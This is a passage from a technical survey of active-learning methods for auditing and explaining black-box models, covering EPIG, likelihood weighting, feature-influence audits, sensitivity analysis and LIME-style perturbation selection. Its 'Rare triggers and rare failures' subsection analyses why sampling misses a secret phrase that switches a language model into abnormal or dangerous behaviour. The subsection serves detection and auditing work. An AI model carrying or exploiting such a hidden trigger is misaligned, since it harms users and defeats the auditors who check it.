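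*When, Where, How* (Frey, November 2026) reports a larger test using tabular foundation models, which predict from a table of labelled rows without retraining. This makes EPIG simple to compute, because one can add a candidate to the table with each possible label in turn and see how the target predictions change. On twenty data sets with budgets of up to 100 labels, this version of EPIG had the highest average final score, 0.578 against 0.536 for random selection, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It beat random selection on 16 of the 20 data sets.

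Frey also found that a rule that spread its choices over the most uncertain half of the pool did better than EPIG for roughly the first 40 labels, because the model's early predictions were too poor to guide the search. A much simpler rule, which finds the targets the model is least sure of and labels their nearest neighbours in the pool, did about as well as EPIG with an eighth of the computation, so knowing the targets seems to matter more than the exact formula. The labels in this test came from existing data sets rather than a black-box model, so the size of the gain may differ for an investigator who can compose queries.

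### Likelihood weighting

EPIG in its usual form gives an input influence in proportion to how often it occurs. An investigator may care more about unusual outputs, such as very high risk scores. Blanchard and Sapsis (2020), in *Output-Weighted Optimal Sampling for Bayesian Experimental Design and Uncertainty Quantification*, use the weight

*w*(*x*) = *p*<sub>x</sub>(*x*) / *p*<sub>μ</sub>(μ(*x*))

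Here *p*<sub>x</sub> is the density of inputs, μ(*x*) is the surrogate's prediction, and *p*<sub>μ</sub> is the density of those predictions over all inputs. To estimate *p*<sub>μ</sub>, the investigator runs the surrogate on a large number of inputs and smooths the resulting histogram, which costs no queries. The simplest acquisition function multiplies the weight by the predictive variance:

*a*(*x*) = σ<sup>2</sup>(*x*) *w*(*x*)

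If there are finitely many input types, a type's weight is its share of all the inputs for which the surrogate predicts the same output. The weights for each predicted output therefore add up to 1, however rare the output is. If the surrogate predicts approval for 99% of applicants and refusal for 1%, the refusals carry half of the total weight instead of 1%.

Blanchard and Sapsis tested the method on a simulated oscillator driven by random forces, in which large responses were rare and came from improbable inputs. Plain uncertainty sampling spread queries evenly over the input space, often at its edges. Weighting inputs by *p*<sub>x</sub> alone kept queries in the centre, where inputs were most probable, and the resulting surrogate missed the extreme responses. The likelihood-weighted rules concentrated queries in a diagonal band that included the inputs causing those responses, and gave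 the most accurate estimate of how often each response occurs.

In *Discovering and forecasting extreme events via active learning in neural operators*, Pickering, Guth and colleagues (2022) applied the same weight with neural networks as surrogates, and used it to find the conditions that precede abnormally large ocean waves. Weighting beat plain uncertainty sampling on problems with up to 20 input dimensions. At 20 dimensions, the competing rules became less accurate as they collected more data.

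### Choosing the reference distribution

When the oracle is a model, even an untypical input gets a usable answer. Weighting queries by density therefore only determines which part of the model's behaviour the investigator learns about, and that part depends on the reference distribution chosen.

Someone who has to predict the credit model's decisions on real applicants should weight queries by the density of *inputs met in use*, which gives almost no weight to the nine-year-old with forty years of employment. A refused applicant wants to know about *inputs near one case*, so explanation methods use weights that fall with distance from that application. Even very common kinds of applicants are then irrelevant if they differ too much from the one refused.

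Some questions call for deliberately unnatural combinations of features, such as the nine-year-old applicant. An investigator may redraw age or employment independently of the other to separate their effects, and some of the resulting applicants could not exist. A security tester may also want to know whether the system rejects impossible applications.

There is strong evidence that these choices matter. In *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026) compared two rules for choosing queries by learning a curve with one input and several peaks from 3 starting points and 25 chosen queries. One rule aimed to reduce ordinary squared error, while the other gave errors exponentially more weight where the output was high.

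| How the queries were chosen | Ordinary error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.92 | 343 |
| To reduce ordinary error | 0.34 | 107 |
| To reduce weighted error | 1.59 | 72 |

Each rule was the best by its own measure, but the weighted rule was worse than choosing at random by the ordinary measure. An investigator who picks a weight for one purpose and later uses the surrogate for another may therefore have been better off without active learning.

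Huang and colleagues also proved that giving some outputs more weight has the same effect as using an unweighted score under altered beliefs, in which inputs likely to produce those outputs are more common. So an investigator who asks for accuracy on refusals is implicitly choosing a reference distribution with more applicants who are likely to be refused. They used this result to derive a weighted version of EPIG. In three classification tasks, it reduced the error on the classes they had marked as important.

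Sometimes nobody can write down the reference distribution in advance because it depends on the answers. A lender might need accurate predictions mainly for applicants with high risk scores, and only the black box can show who they are. Qing, Moss and Sachs (2026), in *Active Learning for Gaussian Process Regression Under Self-Induced Boltzmann Weights*, study targets of this kind, in which an input's weight is proportional to exp(λ*f*(*x*)) for an unknown function *f*. They estimate the weight from the surrogate in every round as

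exp(λμ(*x*) + ½λ<sup>2</sup>σ<sup>2</sup>(*x*))

The second term gives extra weight to inputs whose value is still uncertain, since that value could be high. In a two-dimensional test with 40 queries, this produced a much lower weighted error than random or uncertainty sampling.

For language models, the usual difficulty is getting access to the prompts real users send, which the company running the service holds but outside investigators rarely have. Public test prompts are an easy substitute, but a query then counts as typical if it resembles what the test writers thought to ask.

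### Rare triggers and rare failures

The main objection to density weighting is that a model may fail on the very inputs that get little weight. Suppose a language model gives dangerous instructions in response to one prompt in 10,000. A service that receives a million prompts a day would have about 100 such failures. A surrogate that got only these prompts wrong would still predict the model's behaviour correctly on 99.99% of prompts, so a score based on average prediction gives almost no weight to finding them.

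This is a sound objection to using typicality for every purpose. The typicality-weighted score measures how the model behaves on average. Measuring whether the model ever fails, or how much harm its failures cause, requires a different weight. If one failure on a rare prompt does as much harm as 10,000 ordinary errors, the rare prompts can matter as much as all the others together.

"Rare" can also mean two things with a language model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes work on rare replies to a fixed prompt from work that searches for prompts that make a rare reply likely. Density weighting can cause a search to miss unusual prompts. It still selects common prompts, but finding an unusual reply to one requires repeating that prompt many times.

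An investigator can answer this objection by mixing two reference distributions. Suppose an ordinary prompt has a density weight of 1 and a strange one has 0.001. The strange prompt would need 1,000 times the ordinary prompt's uncertainty to be chosen. If the investigator takes 90% of the weight from this density and 10% from a flat distribution that gives both prompts 1, the strange prompt's weight rises to about 0.1, and ten times the uncertainty is enough. *k-Volume* (2026) goes much further and samples inputs from the pool in inverse proportion to their estimated density. In a large pool, this spreads queries about evenly over the region the pool covers, but it sends many of them to inputs that hardly ever occur.

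*Output weighting* is another reply, and the oscillator shows that it can work. Its weakness is that the weight depends on the output the surrogate predicts. In the oscillator, responses grew as the search moved outwards, so the surrogate could predict large ones before any had been observed. There is no such trend to learn from when a secret phrase switches a model into abnormal behaviour. Until the investigator has observed the phrase's effect, the surrogate predicts an ordinary reply to a prompt containing it, and the formula gives that prompt a very low weight, as it does any rare input with a common predicted output.

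The likelihood weight still contains the input density. In a simulated epidemic, Pickering and colleagues' method ignored a region with very high infections because the conditions for it were so improbable. That was reasonable for their aim of estimating the distribution of outcomes, but it would be a serious omission for someone preparing for the worst case or facing an adversary who can choose the inputs.

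The third option is to *reserve a share of the budget* for queries chosen without the score. Frey draws a third of the shortlisted candidates at random but still uses the score to make the final choice, so this is not a true reserve. If a failure occupies a fraction *q* of the distribution that reserved queries are drawn from, the probability that *n* reserved queries all miss it is (1 − *q*)<sup>n</sup>. For a failure on 1% of inputs, 100 reserved queries miss it 37% of the time and 300 miss it 5% of the time. For a failure on one prompt in 10,000, reaching the same 5% takes about 30,000 queries.

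A reserve is therefore good protection against moderately rare failures that the surrogate does not point to. Finding very rare ones this way takes too many queries, unless the investigator can draw the reserved queries from a distribution in which such failures are more common, such as prompts that have made other models fail. If the failure depends on a single secret phrase and the investigator has no such distribution, neither a mixture nor a reserve avoids the exhaustive search required in Angluin's example of the unknown string.

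## Which inputs reveal the influence of a single feature?

To find out whether a credit model uses age, an investigator may have to query it about very rare kinds of applicants. *Supervising Feature Influence* (Sen, Mardziel and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a lender whose younger applicants mostly have low incomes and whose older applicants mostly have high ones. Models that decide on income alone, age alone, or a combination of the two would make nearly the same decisions about real applicants.

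The difference can matter legally. As Sen and colleagues note, a lender may be able to justify using income even if this leads to more approvals in one age group, but may have no such justification for using age directly. The difference also matters if the mix of applicants changes and young high earners start to apply.

Suppose 96% of applicants fit the pattern and 4% do not. The "strict" model below approves only older applicants with high incomes.

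| Applicant | Share of applicants | Income model | Age model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, low income | 48% | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Older, high income | 48% | approve | approve | approve |
| Young, high income | 2% | approve | refuse | refuse |
| Older, low income | 2% | refuse | approve | refuse |

An investigator who queries real applicants at random needs 25 queries on average to find an applicant for whom the income model and the age model give different outputs. If these three models are the only possibilities, two chosen queries identify the right one: a young applicant with a high income and an older applicant with a low income.

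### Redrawing one feature

Sen and colleagues define feature influence by a random experiment. Take a random applicant *X*, replace feature *f* with a value drawn from that feature's distribution in the population, independently of everything else about the applicant, and call the result *X*′. The influence of *f* on a model *h* is the probability that the decision changes:

ι<sub>f</sub>(*h*) = P(*h*(*X*) ≠ *h*(*X*′))

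The distribution of *X*′ is the counterfactual distribution for *f*. In the example, redrawing age spreads *X*′ evenly over the four groups, so mismatched applicants make up 50% of the counterfactual distribution instead of 4%. The influence of age is 0 in the income model, 0.5 in the age model and 0.25 in the strict model. It cannot exceed 0.5 here because half of all redraws return the original age group.

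This measure belongs to a family called *quantitative input influence*, which Datta, Sen and Zick introduced in 2016. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017) explains individual predictions with another member of the family, the average change in a user's predicted film rating over redraws of one feature. Redrawing a single feature can miss joint effects. If a model approves anyone with either a high income or large savings, an applicant with both is still approved when only one of them changes. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (2017) describes the extension to sets of features, which uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory, to average the extra effect of redrawing a feature over the sets of other features that might already have been redrawn.

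With 400 pairs of *X* and *X*′, an investigator can estimate influence directly, without a surrogate, with a standard error of at most 0.025. A single pair with different answers is enough to show that the feature has some influence. If the influence is 1%, about 300 pairs, or 600 queries, will include such a pair with 95% probability, by the same calculation as for reserved queries and a failure on 1% of inputs. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) uses this kind of random testing as its baseline.

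The number of queries needed grows with the number of features. Measuring twenty features with 400 pairs each takes 8,400 queries, even if the same 400 original applicants are used for every feature. If the investigator trains a surrogate instead, every query can inform the estimates for all the features, and the investigator can then redraw features on the surrogate without querying the black box again. But the result is only useful if each feature influences the surrogate as it influences the black box, and high fidelity on real applicants does not ensure that.

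### Why agreement on real data is not enough

Sen and colleagues prove two theorems about this. The first applies when a region of inputs contains at most a fraction ε of the data, but redrawing *f* moves a fraction γ of inputs from outside the region into it. Then for any model *h*, there is a model that differs from *h* on at most ε of the data and in which *f* has an influence of at least γ/2. There is also such a model in which the influence is at most 1 − γ/2.

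To prove this, we build a new model that keeps *h*'s outputs outside the region and assigns the outputs inside it by coin toss. The new model can differ from *h* only inside the region, which holds at most ε of the data. When a redraw moves an input into the region, the old output is fixed and the new one is a coin toss, so they differ half the time. The influence averaged over all possible tosses is therefore at least γ/2, and some set of tosses gives an influence at least that high. The outputs also match half the time, so the average is at most 1 − γ/2, and some set of tosses gives an influence no higher than that.

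In the example, the region consists of the two mismatched groups. It holds 4% of the data, and redrawing age moves 48% of applicants into it, so the theorem guarantees that some model has an age influence of at least 0.24. Approving or rejecting each group gives four possible models, which are the three in the table and a "lenient" model that approves both groups. Their age influences are 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which average 0.25.

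The proof allows any function, including ones that no learning algorithm would produce. But the problem remains even if we only allow simple models, because the income and age models are about as simple as a model can be.

The second theorem gives a sufficient condition. If two models differ on at most ε<sub>1</sub> of the data and at most ε<sub>2</sub> of the counterfactual distribution for *f*, their influences for *f* differ by at most ε<sub>1</sub> + ε<sub>2</sub>. This holds because a redraw can change one model's output and not the other's only if the models differ on the original input or the redrawn one. The income and age models differ on 4% of the data and 50% of the counterfactual distribution, so the bound is 0.54, close to the true gap of 0.5.

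A surrogate that matches the black box on 98% of real applicants and 95% of redrawn ones therefore gives the influence to within 0.07. That is good enough for a feature with an influence of 0.4, but a feature with an estimated influence of 0.05 could have a true influence of zero. Each feature has its own counterfactual distribution, so the investigator has to check fidelity separately for every feature that matters.

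### Choosing the feature, then the input

Sen and colleagues turned the second theorem into an active learning algorithm with two stages, the choice of a feature and the choice of inputs:

1. Train a model on the available data and calculate the influence of each feature.
2. Choose a feature, for example because its influence looks suspiciously high.
3. Draw a batch of inputs from that feature's counterfactual distribution.
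4. Have the oracle label them, add them to the training data and retrain.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, or until the influences stop changing.

They designed it to correct a model during training, with a human expert choosing the feature. In the experiment, however, another trained model supplied the labels, so the test also shows how well a surrogate can recover a black box's influences. They trained the labelling model on Adult, a standard data set of census records. They then removed all records that met a randomly generated condition, which created artificial correlations in the rest, and trained the surrogate on part of the remaining data. Each run had 20 rounds of 200 queries, or 4,000 in total, and they averaged the results over 50 runs.

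The experiments compared three ways of choosing queries. The *guided* version chose the feature whose influence was furthest from its value in the labelling model, the *random* version chose a feature at random, and the *non-counterfactual* version queried more records from the biased data. With guided selection, the influences converged on those of the labelling model. They also converged with random selection, but more slowly. The non-counterfactual version barely changed the influences, although it received just as many labels. The counterfactual queries in the first two versions did not increase the error on the biased data, and they reduced it on the full data set. Influences converged in the same way for logistic regression, decision trees and random forests.

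The guided version used the true influences, which the surrogate is supposed to estimate and no real investigator would know. Its lead over random selection therefore suggests how much a good choice of feature could save. An investigator could try to get part of that saving by fitting several surrogates to the same answers, calculating each feature's influence in every one, and choosing the feature whose influence varies most across the surrogates.

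All versions drew inputs at random within the chosen feature, so the second stage was passive sampling. In the credit example, half of those queries would describe ordinary applicants whose decisions the surrogate can already predict.

### Using uncertainty and density to pick the input

Suppose the investigator's committee of surrogates is the income, age and strict models. Two members drawn at random, with replacement, disagree about a mismatched applicant with probability 0.44. Suppose they also disagree about an ordinary applicant with probability 0.10, because the members treat debts slightly differently. The table shows these probabilities multiplied by four possible density weights.

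| Density weight | Ordinary applicant | Mismatched applicant | Score selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.44 | Mismatched |
| Real applicants | 0.10 × 0.48 = 0.048 | 0.44 × 0.02 = 0.009 | Ordinary |
| Counterfactual distribution | 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 | 0.44 × 0.25 = 0.110 | Mismatched |
| Equal mixture of the two | 0.10 × 0.365 = 0.037 | 0.44 × 0.135 = 0.059 | Mismatched |

Weighting by the density of real applicants suppresses the inputs that distinguish the models. The counterfactual distribution avoids this problem and still keeps the search away from extreme values, because every redrawn age or income belongs to somebody in the population. The mixture is equal because the second theorem adds the two error rates. An investigator interested in several features could mix in the counterfactual distribution of each, or use the mixture as the target distribution for EPIG, the score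 based on expected improvement in predictions.

No published experiment appears to use uncertainty or density to choose inputs within Sen and colleagues' loop, so the size of the gain is unknown. The closest evidence comes from work on training image classifiers. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) considers a training set in which all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. A classifier could learn to recognise the animal or the background, and one labelled image of a cow in the desert would show which it should have learned.

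The DivDis method trains a network with several outputs, or heads. Every head has to fit the training labels, but the heads' predictions have to be nearly statistically independent on unlabelled images in which the correlation from the training data no longer holds. Independence is a better requirement than disagreement, since a head that always predicts the opposite of another relies on the same features. The method then requests labels for the images on which the heads differ most, and keeps the most accurate head. In a test with pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, one label chosen this way was enough to find the better head, while random selection needed more.

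Lee and colleagues also tested several methods on photographs of birds, using training images in which every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land. An ordinary committee of two networks, followed by the same selection step, reached 36.0% accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background, compared with 82.4% for DivDis. Networks trained separately on the same data tend to learn the same easy feature. If all the surrogates in a committee rely on age, they will agree about the mismatched applicants, and the uncertainty score will not select them. The committee therefore needs surrogates that differ on the counterfactual distribution. Someone probing a black box can redraw features to generate the unlabelled inputs needed to build such a committee.

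These experiments measured accuracy rather than influence, and the labels came from existing data sets. They support using disagreement to choose atypical inputs, but not any particular estimate of how much an auditor would save by doing so.

Yadav and colleagues propose a rule aimed more directly at the auditor's question. The auditor keeps a list of all models that fit the answers so far and sends the query that shrinks the list most in the worst case. The audit stops when all remaining models give the same verdict on the property in question, even if it is still unclear which model is right. Suppose the four ways of filling in the credit example are the only possibilities, and the auditor asks whether age has any influence. The first query is a young applicant with a high income. A refusal leaves the age and strict models, which both use age, so the audit is over. After an approval, the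 auditor queries an older applicant with a low income to tell the income model from the lenient one.

For large models, nobody can list all the possibilities. Yadav and colleagues tested a specialised auditor on decision trees fitted to the Adult data. It took 9 to 11 queries on average to detect that the trees used gender, while random testing took 160 to 299. However, each answer included the path the input followed through the tree, which an ordinary black box does not reveal.

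### Global sensitivity analysis

Engineers face a similar problem with slow simulators. *Global sensitivity analysis* measures how much each input contributes to variation in a numerical output. Most of this work assumes that the inputs vary independently, so the input distribution already includes unusual combinations, and the main difficulty is how long each run takes.

A common measure is the *Sobol index*. For an output *Y*, the first-order index of feature *f* is

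*S*<sub>f</sub> = Var(E[*Y* | *X*<sub>f</sub>]) / Var(*Y*)

A feature's first-order Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that the feature explains by itself. The *total* index also includes its interactions with other features. If the features are independent and the output is a decision coded as 0 or 1, the influence defined by Sen and colleagues equals 2 Var(*Y*) times the total index. For example, if the four groups of applicants were equally common, the strict model would approve a quarter of all applicants, and the variance would be 0.1875. The total index of age would be two thirds, so the influence of age would be 0.25.

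Another measure averages the squared slope of the output along each feature, so that rises and falls don't cancel out. The total Sobol index is at most this average times a constant that depends on the feature's distribution, divided by the output's variance. If this upper limit is very low, it can rule the feature out. The measure only works when the model outputs a score, because the slope of a yes-or-no decision is zero almost everywhere.

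Belakaria, Letham and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Derivative-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis with Gaussian Processes*, developed the first acquisition functions for these slope measures. A Gaussian process surrogate fitted to ordinary answers also gives an estimate of the slope at every point, with a variance. Let τ<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup> be the variance of the slope along feature *i* at a candidate, σ<sup>2</sup> the variance of the output there, and *c*<sub>i</sub> the covariance between the two. Without noise, querying the candidate reduces the variance of the slope to

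τ<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup> − *c*<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup> / σ<sup>2</sup>

One of their scores is the current variance, summed over the features. Another is the expected reduction in variance, and a third is the information gain, the sum of the drops in log τ<sub>i</sub>. With the surrogate's settings fixed, none of these depends on the black box's outputs. The versions for squared slopes do depend on them, because the variance of a squared slope is 4τ<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>*m*<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup> + 2τ<sub>i</sub><sup>4</sup>, where *m*<sub>i</sub> is the estimated slope. These versions therefore give higher scores to candidates in steep regions.

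The best query for learning a slope is often right next to an earlier one, since two nearby points show how fast the output changes. A query chosen to reduce uncertainty about the output itself tends to fall in the gaps between earlier queries. But proximity alone does not explain the gain from choosing queries to learn the slope. When Belakaria and colleagues paired evenly spread points with slightly shifted copies, the pairs did not do significantly better than evenly spread points alone.

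They tested their scores on thirteen problems with 2 to 20 features, including car safety simulations, using 5 random starting points, 30 chosen queries and 50 runs. The slope-based scores generally gave more accurate sensitivity estimates than evenly spread points or scores based on uncertainty about the output, and information gain was usually the best. On the problems with 15 and 20 features, the older methods hardly reduced their error over 30 queries, while the slope-based scores kept improving. On those problems, the simple variance score matched or beat information gain, perhaps because information gain picks queries too close to earlier ones.

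Lambert, Helbert and Lauvernet (2026), in *Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, criticise these scores for treating the slopes along different features as unrelated and considering a query's effect only at its own location. Their main score estimates how much a query would reduce uncertainty about the squared slopes across a sample of points from the input distribution. It gave the most accurate slope measures on their test functions. Belakaria and colleagues had tried global versions of their own scores and found no substantial improvement, so the advantage may come from treating the slopes jointly, or from choosing more queries (ten per feature).

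For total Sobol indices, the scores of Lambert and colleagues performed about as well as the alternatives, and randomised sampling was sometimes best. Chauhan, Ojeda-Tuz and colleagues offer one explanation in an earlier study, *On Active Learning for Gaussian Process-based Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2023). They point out that a Sobol index is a ratio, and that a better estimate of its numerator or denominator can make the estimated ratio less accurate. Suppose the true values are 4 and 8, so the index is 0.5. Estimates of 3 and 6 also give 0.5. If further queries correct the denominator to 8 but leave the numerator at 3, the estimated index falls to 0.375.

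Chauhan and colleagues saw this on a standard function with three features. Their method estimated both variances more accurately than random sampling, but its error on the two non-zero indices was about the same as random sampling's. Their rules did better than random sampling on a function with five features, but none beat it on one with fifteen. The rules were most useful for quickly identifying features with very small indices, for which the error in the denominator hardly matters.

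That was enough for their application, a wind tunnel in which each experiment took about 20 minutes and ten parameters controlled the roughness of the floor. An early version of their method chose one parameter and its value by expected improvement, then drew the other nine at random. The algorithm of Sen and colleagues also chooses the feature, but draws its value at random. After 300 experiments, the team found that only two parameters had a considerable effect of their own and a third mattered through its interactions. They could leave the other seven out of later experiments.

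When inputs are not independent, researchers have to decide how to handle impossible combinations. In a model of pesticide run-off where two soil properties occur only in certain combinations, Lambert and colleagues multiplied their method's score by a penalty that falls towards zero for unrealistic combinations. This makes sense for a simulator that will only receive realistic soils. In an audit for the use of age, though, the same penalty could remove the mismatched applicants and leave the models indistinguishable.

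Impossible inputs still deserve some caution in an audit. A credit model's answer for a nine-year-old with forty years of employment may be an accident of training, and if many redraws produce applicants like this, the measured influence will partly reflect such accidents. An auditor can keep these redraws but report the influence separately for plausible and implausible applicants. A large influence among plausible applicants is stronger evidence that the feature will affect real decisions.

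## How should perturbations be chosen to explain one decision?

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, explains a single decision by fitting a simple surrogate to the black box's answers around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in 2016. To find out why the credit model refused an applicant, an investigator using LIME would do the following:

1. Make several hundred perturbations by changing features of the application at random.
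2. Send each one to the black box and record its approval score.
3. Give each perturbation a locality weight, a number between 0 and 1 that falls with its distance from the original application.
4. Fit a linear surrogate that minimises the weighted sum of squared errors.
5. Read the surrogate's coefficients as the explanation.

Suppose the coefficients are +0.04 per extra 1,000 of income and −0.01 per extra 1,000 of debt. Near this application, earning 1,000 more raises the score as much as owing 4,000 less. LIME divides an image into patches called superpixels, and each perturbation hides some of them.

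A common locality weight is

π(*z*) = exp(−*D*<sup>2</sup> / *w*<sup>2</sup>)

where *D* is the distance from the original input and *w* is the *kernel width*. A perturbation at distance *w* has a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away has a weight of 0.02.

Because the perturbations are random, repeated runs can disagree. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) found that LIME produced contradictory feature importances with 100 perturbations and with 2,000 for the same defendant in COMPAS, a data set of criminal records for predicting reoffending. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) traced the instability to small locality weights. LIME's fitting step also shrinks every coefficient towards zero, and this shrinkage dominates when the weights are tiny. If a single feature takes the values −1 and 1 and each of *n* perturbations has weight π, the estimate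 is *n*π/(*n*π + 1) times the true slope. With 1,000 perturbations of weight 0.001, that is half the true slope. When all the coefficients are close to zero, small random differences between runs can change their order. GLIME avoids the problem by drawing more of its perturbations near the input, so that they need no weights.

### BayesLIME and predictive variance

Slack and colleagues kept LIME's weights and turned its surrogate into the Bayesian linear regression described earlier. This gives the same coefficient estimates as LIME, with an error bar on each. They calculated 95% intervals from 100 perturbations, and 91% to 97% of these intervals contained the value obtained from 10,000 perturbations.

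The error bars also give an estimate of how many queries an explanation needs. If each perturbation keeps or changes each feature with equal probability, a 95% interval that extends *m* either side of a coefficient takes about

4*s*<sup>2</sup> / [π̄ (*m*/1.96)<sup>2</sup>]

queries, where *s*<sup>2</sup> is the surrogate's average weighted squared error on the seed queries and π̄ is the average locality weight. With *s*<sup>2</sup> = 0.02 and π̄ = 0.5, a margin of 0.05 takes about 246 queries and a margin of 0.025 takes about 983. The number varies a lot between inputs. For pictures of the handwritten digit 4, Slack and colleagues' estimates ran from 200 to 5,000 even at the loosest precision they tried.

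To reduce these numbers, BayesLIME chooses its perturbations by predictive variance, (1 + *z*<sup>T</sup>V*z*)*s*<sup>2</sup>. In each round it draws a pool of candidates and samples a batch from it, favouring those with the highest variance. Slack and colleagues tested this on 100 photographs of French bulldogs, using an explanation from 10,000 random perturbations as the reference. BayesLIME came within a fixed distance of the reference after 300 queries, while random sampling needed more than 450. They also built a Bayesian version of SHAP, a method that fits a similar surrogate to estimate Shapley values. Averaged over both methods, the Bayesian versions were 53% more stable than the originals when stability was measured by comparing the explanations of slightly different inputs.

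### UnRAvEL and US-LIME

BayesLIME's score ignores the candidate's locality weight, so it can select a distant perturbation that gets almost no weight in the fit. Two other methods account for closeness when choosing perturbations.

UnRAvEL, from Saini and Prasad (2021), in *Select Wisely and Explain*, uses a Gaussian process as its surrogate and selects the input with the highest value of

σ(*x*) − ‖*x* − *x*<sub>0</sub> − σ̄ε / log *n*‖

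Here σ(*x*) is the surrogate's standard deviation at the candidate and *x*<sub>0</sub> is the input to explain. The last term is a random offset calculated from the average spread σ̄ of the features, a random number ε and the number of queries *n*. The explanation comes either from the Gaussian process's length scales or from a linear model fitted to the same queries.

As queries accumulate, the standard deviation falls and the distance term dominates, so UnRAvEL eventually queries *x*<sub>0</sub> repeatedly. Saini and Prasad regard this as convergence and a sign that the search can stop, while Chugh and colleagues regard the repeated selection of nearby points as a source of bias. The late queries are wasted if the black box has fixed parameters, because the same input returns the same output.

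*US-LIME* (Saadatfar and Kiani Zadegan, 2024) selects perturbations close to both the original input and the decision boundary. To see why the boundary matters, suppose the loan model returns only decisions, the threshold is 41,300 and the refused applicant earns 20,000. If no perturbation raises the income by more than 10,000, the model refuses them all and every coefficient is zero. *ABLE* (2025) makes the same objection to LIME in general, arguing that sampling that favours points near the input can miss the boundary and give a poor local approximation. The objection is weaker if the model returns a score, since the score can rise with income long before the decision changes.

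US-LIME uses class probabilities to measure how close each candidate is to the decision boundary. If these probabilities come from the black box, every candidate requires a query, including those that US-LIME then discards. The method may improve the explanation, but it does not save queries as a score calculated on the surrogate can.

### Deriving EAGLE's rule

EAGLE multiplies uncertainty by closeness, and the product follows from expected information gain. The surrogate assumes that an answer with locality weight π has noise variance σ<sup>2</sup>/π, so distant answers are less reliable evidence about the coefficients. If the noise level is known and all weights are 1, querying *z* lowers the entropy of the coefficients by ½ log(1 + *z*<sup>T</sup>V*z*). With locality weights, the query adds π(*z*)*zz*<sup>T</sup> to V<sup>−1</sup> instead of *zz*<sup>T</sup>, so the entropy falls by

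½ log(1 + π(*z*) *z*<sup>T</sup>V*z*)

This is highest for the candidate with the highest π(*z*) *z*<sup>T</sup>V*z*. As with BayesLIME, the black box's answers do not affect the ranking.

The rule has the same form as information density, with the locality weight as the density. Settles and Craven had to pick the exponent β by hand, but here the noise assumption fixes it at 1. The investigator must still choose the kernel width, and this choice matters a great deal. The table compares candidates before any queries are made. It measures features as changes from the original application and uses a kernel width of 1 and *s*<sup>2</sup> = 1.

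| Distance from the input | Locality weight | BayesLIME's score | EAGLE's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.25 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.001 |

BayesLIME ranks the most distant candidate highest. EAGLE's score peaks at a distance equal to the kernel width, *w*, because a very small change is weak evidence about a slope and a very large one has almost no weight. Doubling the kernel width moves EAGLE's first queries twice as far from the input being explained, and the explanation then describes a larger neighbourhood.

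### Limits on information and error

Chugh and colleagues prove two bounds, for *d* features and perturbations no longer than 1. The first concerns the total information after *t* queries. The determinant of V<sup>−1</sup> is the product of its *d* eigenvalues. These add up to at most *d* + *t*, and their product is largest when they are all equal, so the total information gain is at most

(*d*/2) log(1 + *t*/*d*)

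For ten features, this ceiling is 17 bits after 100 queries, 28 after 500 and 33 after 1,000. Returns diminish quickly because each query makes later ones in similar directions less informative. The proof doesn't use EAGLE's rule, so the ceiling applies to any method, including random perturbations, and doesn't show that EAGLE learns more.

The second bound concerns the error in the coefficients. It assumes that the black box really is linear near the input, apart from random noise, and that the queries cover every direction. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the weighted sum of *zz*<sup>T</sup> must be at least κ*t* for some positive κ. With probability 1 − δ, the error is then at most ν after a number of queries on the order of

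(*d* + log(1/δ)) / (κν<sup>2</sup>)

Halving the error takes about four times as many queries, as in BayesLIME's formula. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra queries, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Chugh and colleagues describe the growth with the number of features as linear, which holds only if κ stays fixed. For perturbations of length at most 1, the *d* eigenvalues add up to at most *t*, so the smallest cannot exceed *t*/*d* and κ cannot exceed 1/*d*. The number of queries in the bound therefore grows at least as fast as *d*².

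The guarantee is also loose at realistic budgets. With ten features, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a true coefficient vector of length 0.5 and the best possible κ, the full formula requires about 1,030 queries for an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, and about 4,140 for an error of 0.05. Chugh and colleagues' experiments used 500. The bound also doesn't depend on EAGLE's rule, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

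### Stability over repeated runs

Chugh and colleagues explained 50 inputs from each of six data sets. The black box was a random forest for the four tabular sets and a neural network for the two image sets. EAGLE began with 10 random perturbations, then chose batches of 10 from pools of 1,000 until it had made 500 queries.

They measured stability by repeating each explanation and comparing the five most important features. The *Jaccard similarity* of two lists is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two five-feature lists that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67. The comparison included Tilia, a version of LIME that fits a small decision tree instead of a linear surrogate.

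| Method | COMPAS | German Credit | Adult | Magic | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE | 0.802 | 0.775 | 0.822 | 0.785 | 0.861 | 0.825 |
| BayesLIME | 0.770 | 0.631 | 0.674 | 0.617 | 0.765 | 0.755 |
| LIME | 0.772 | 0.645 | 0.669 | 0.647 | 0.733 | 0.704 |
| Tilia | 0.834 | 0.721 | 0.783 | 0.647 | 0.733 | 0.734 |
| GLIME | 0.635 | 0.546 | 0.559 | 0.624 | 0.519 | 0.920 |
| US-LIME | 0.525 | 0.400 | 0.419 | 0.587 | 0.749 | 0.760 |
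| UnRAvEL | 0.501 | 0.332 | 0.276 | 0.427 | 0.148 | 0.099 |

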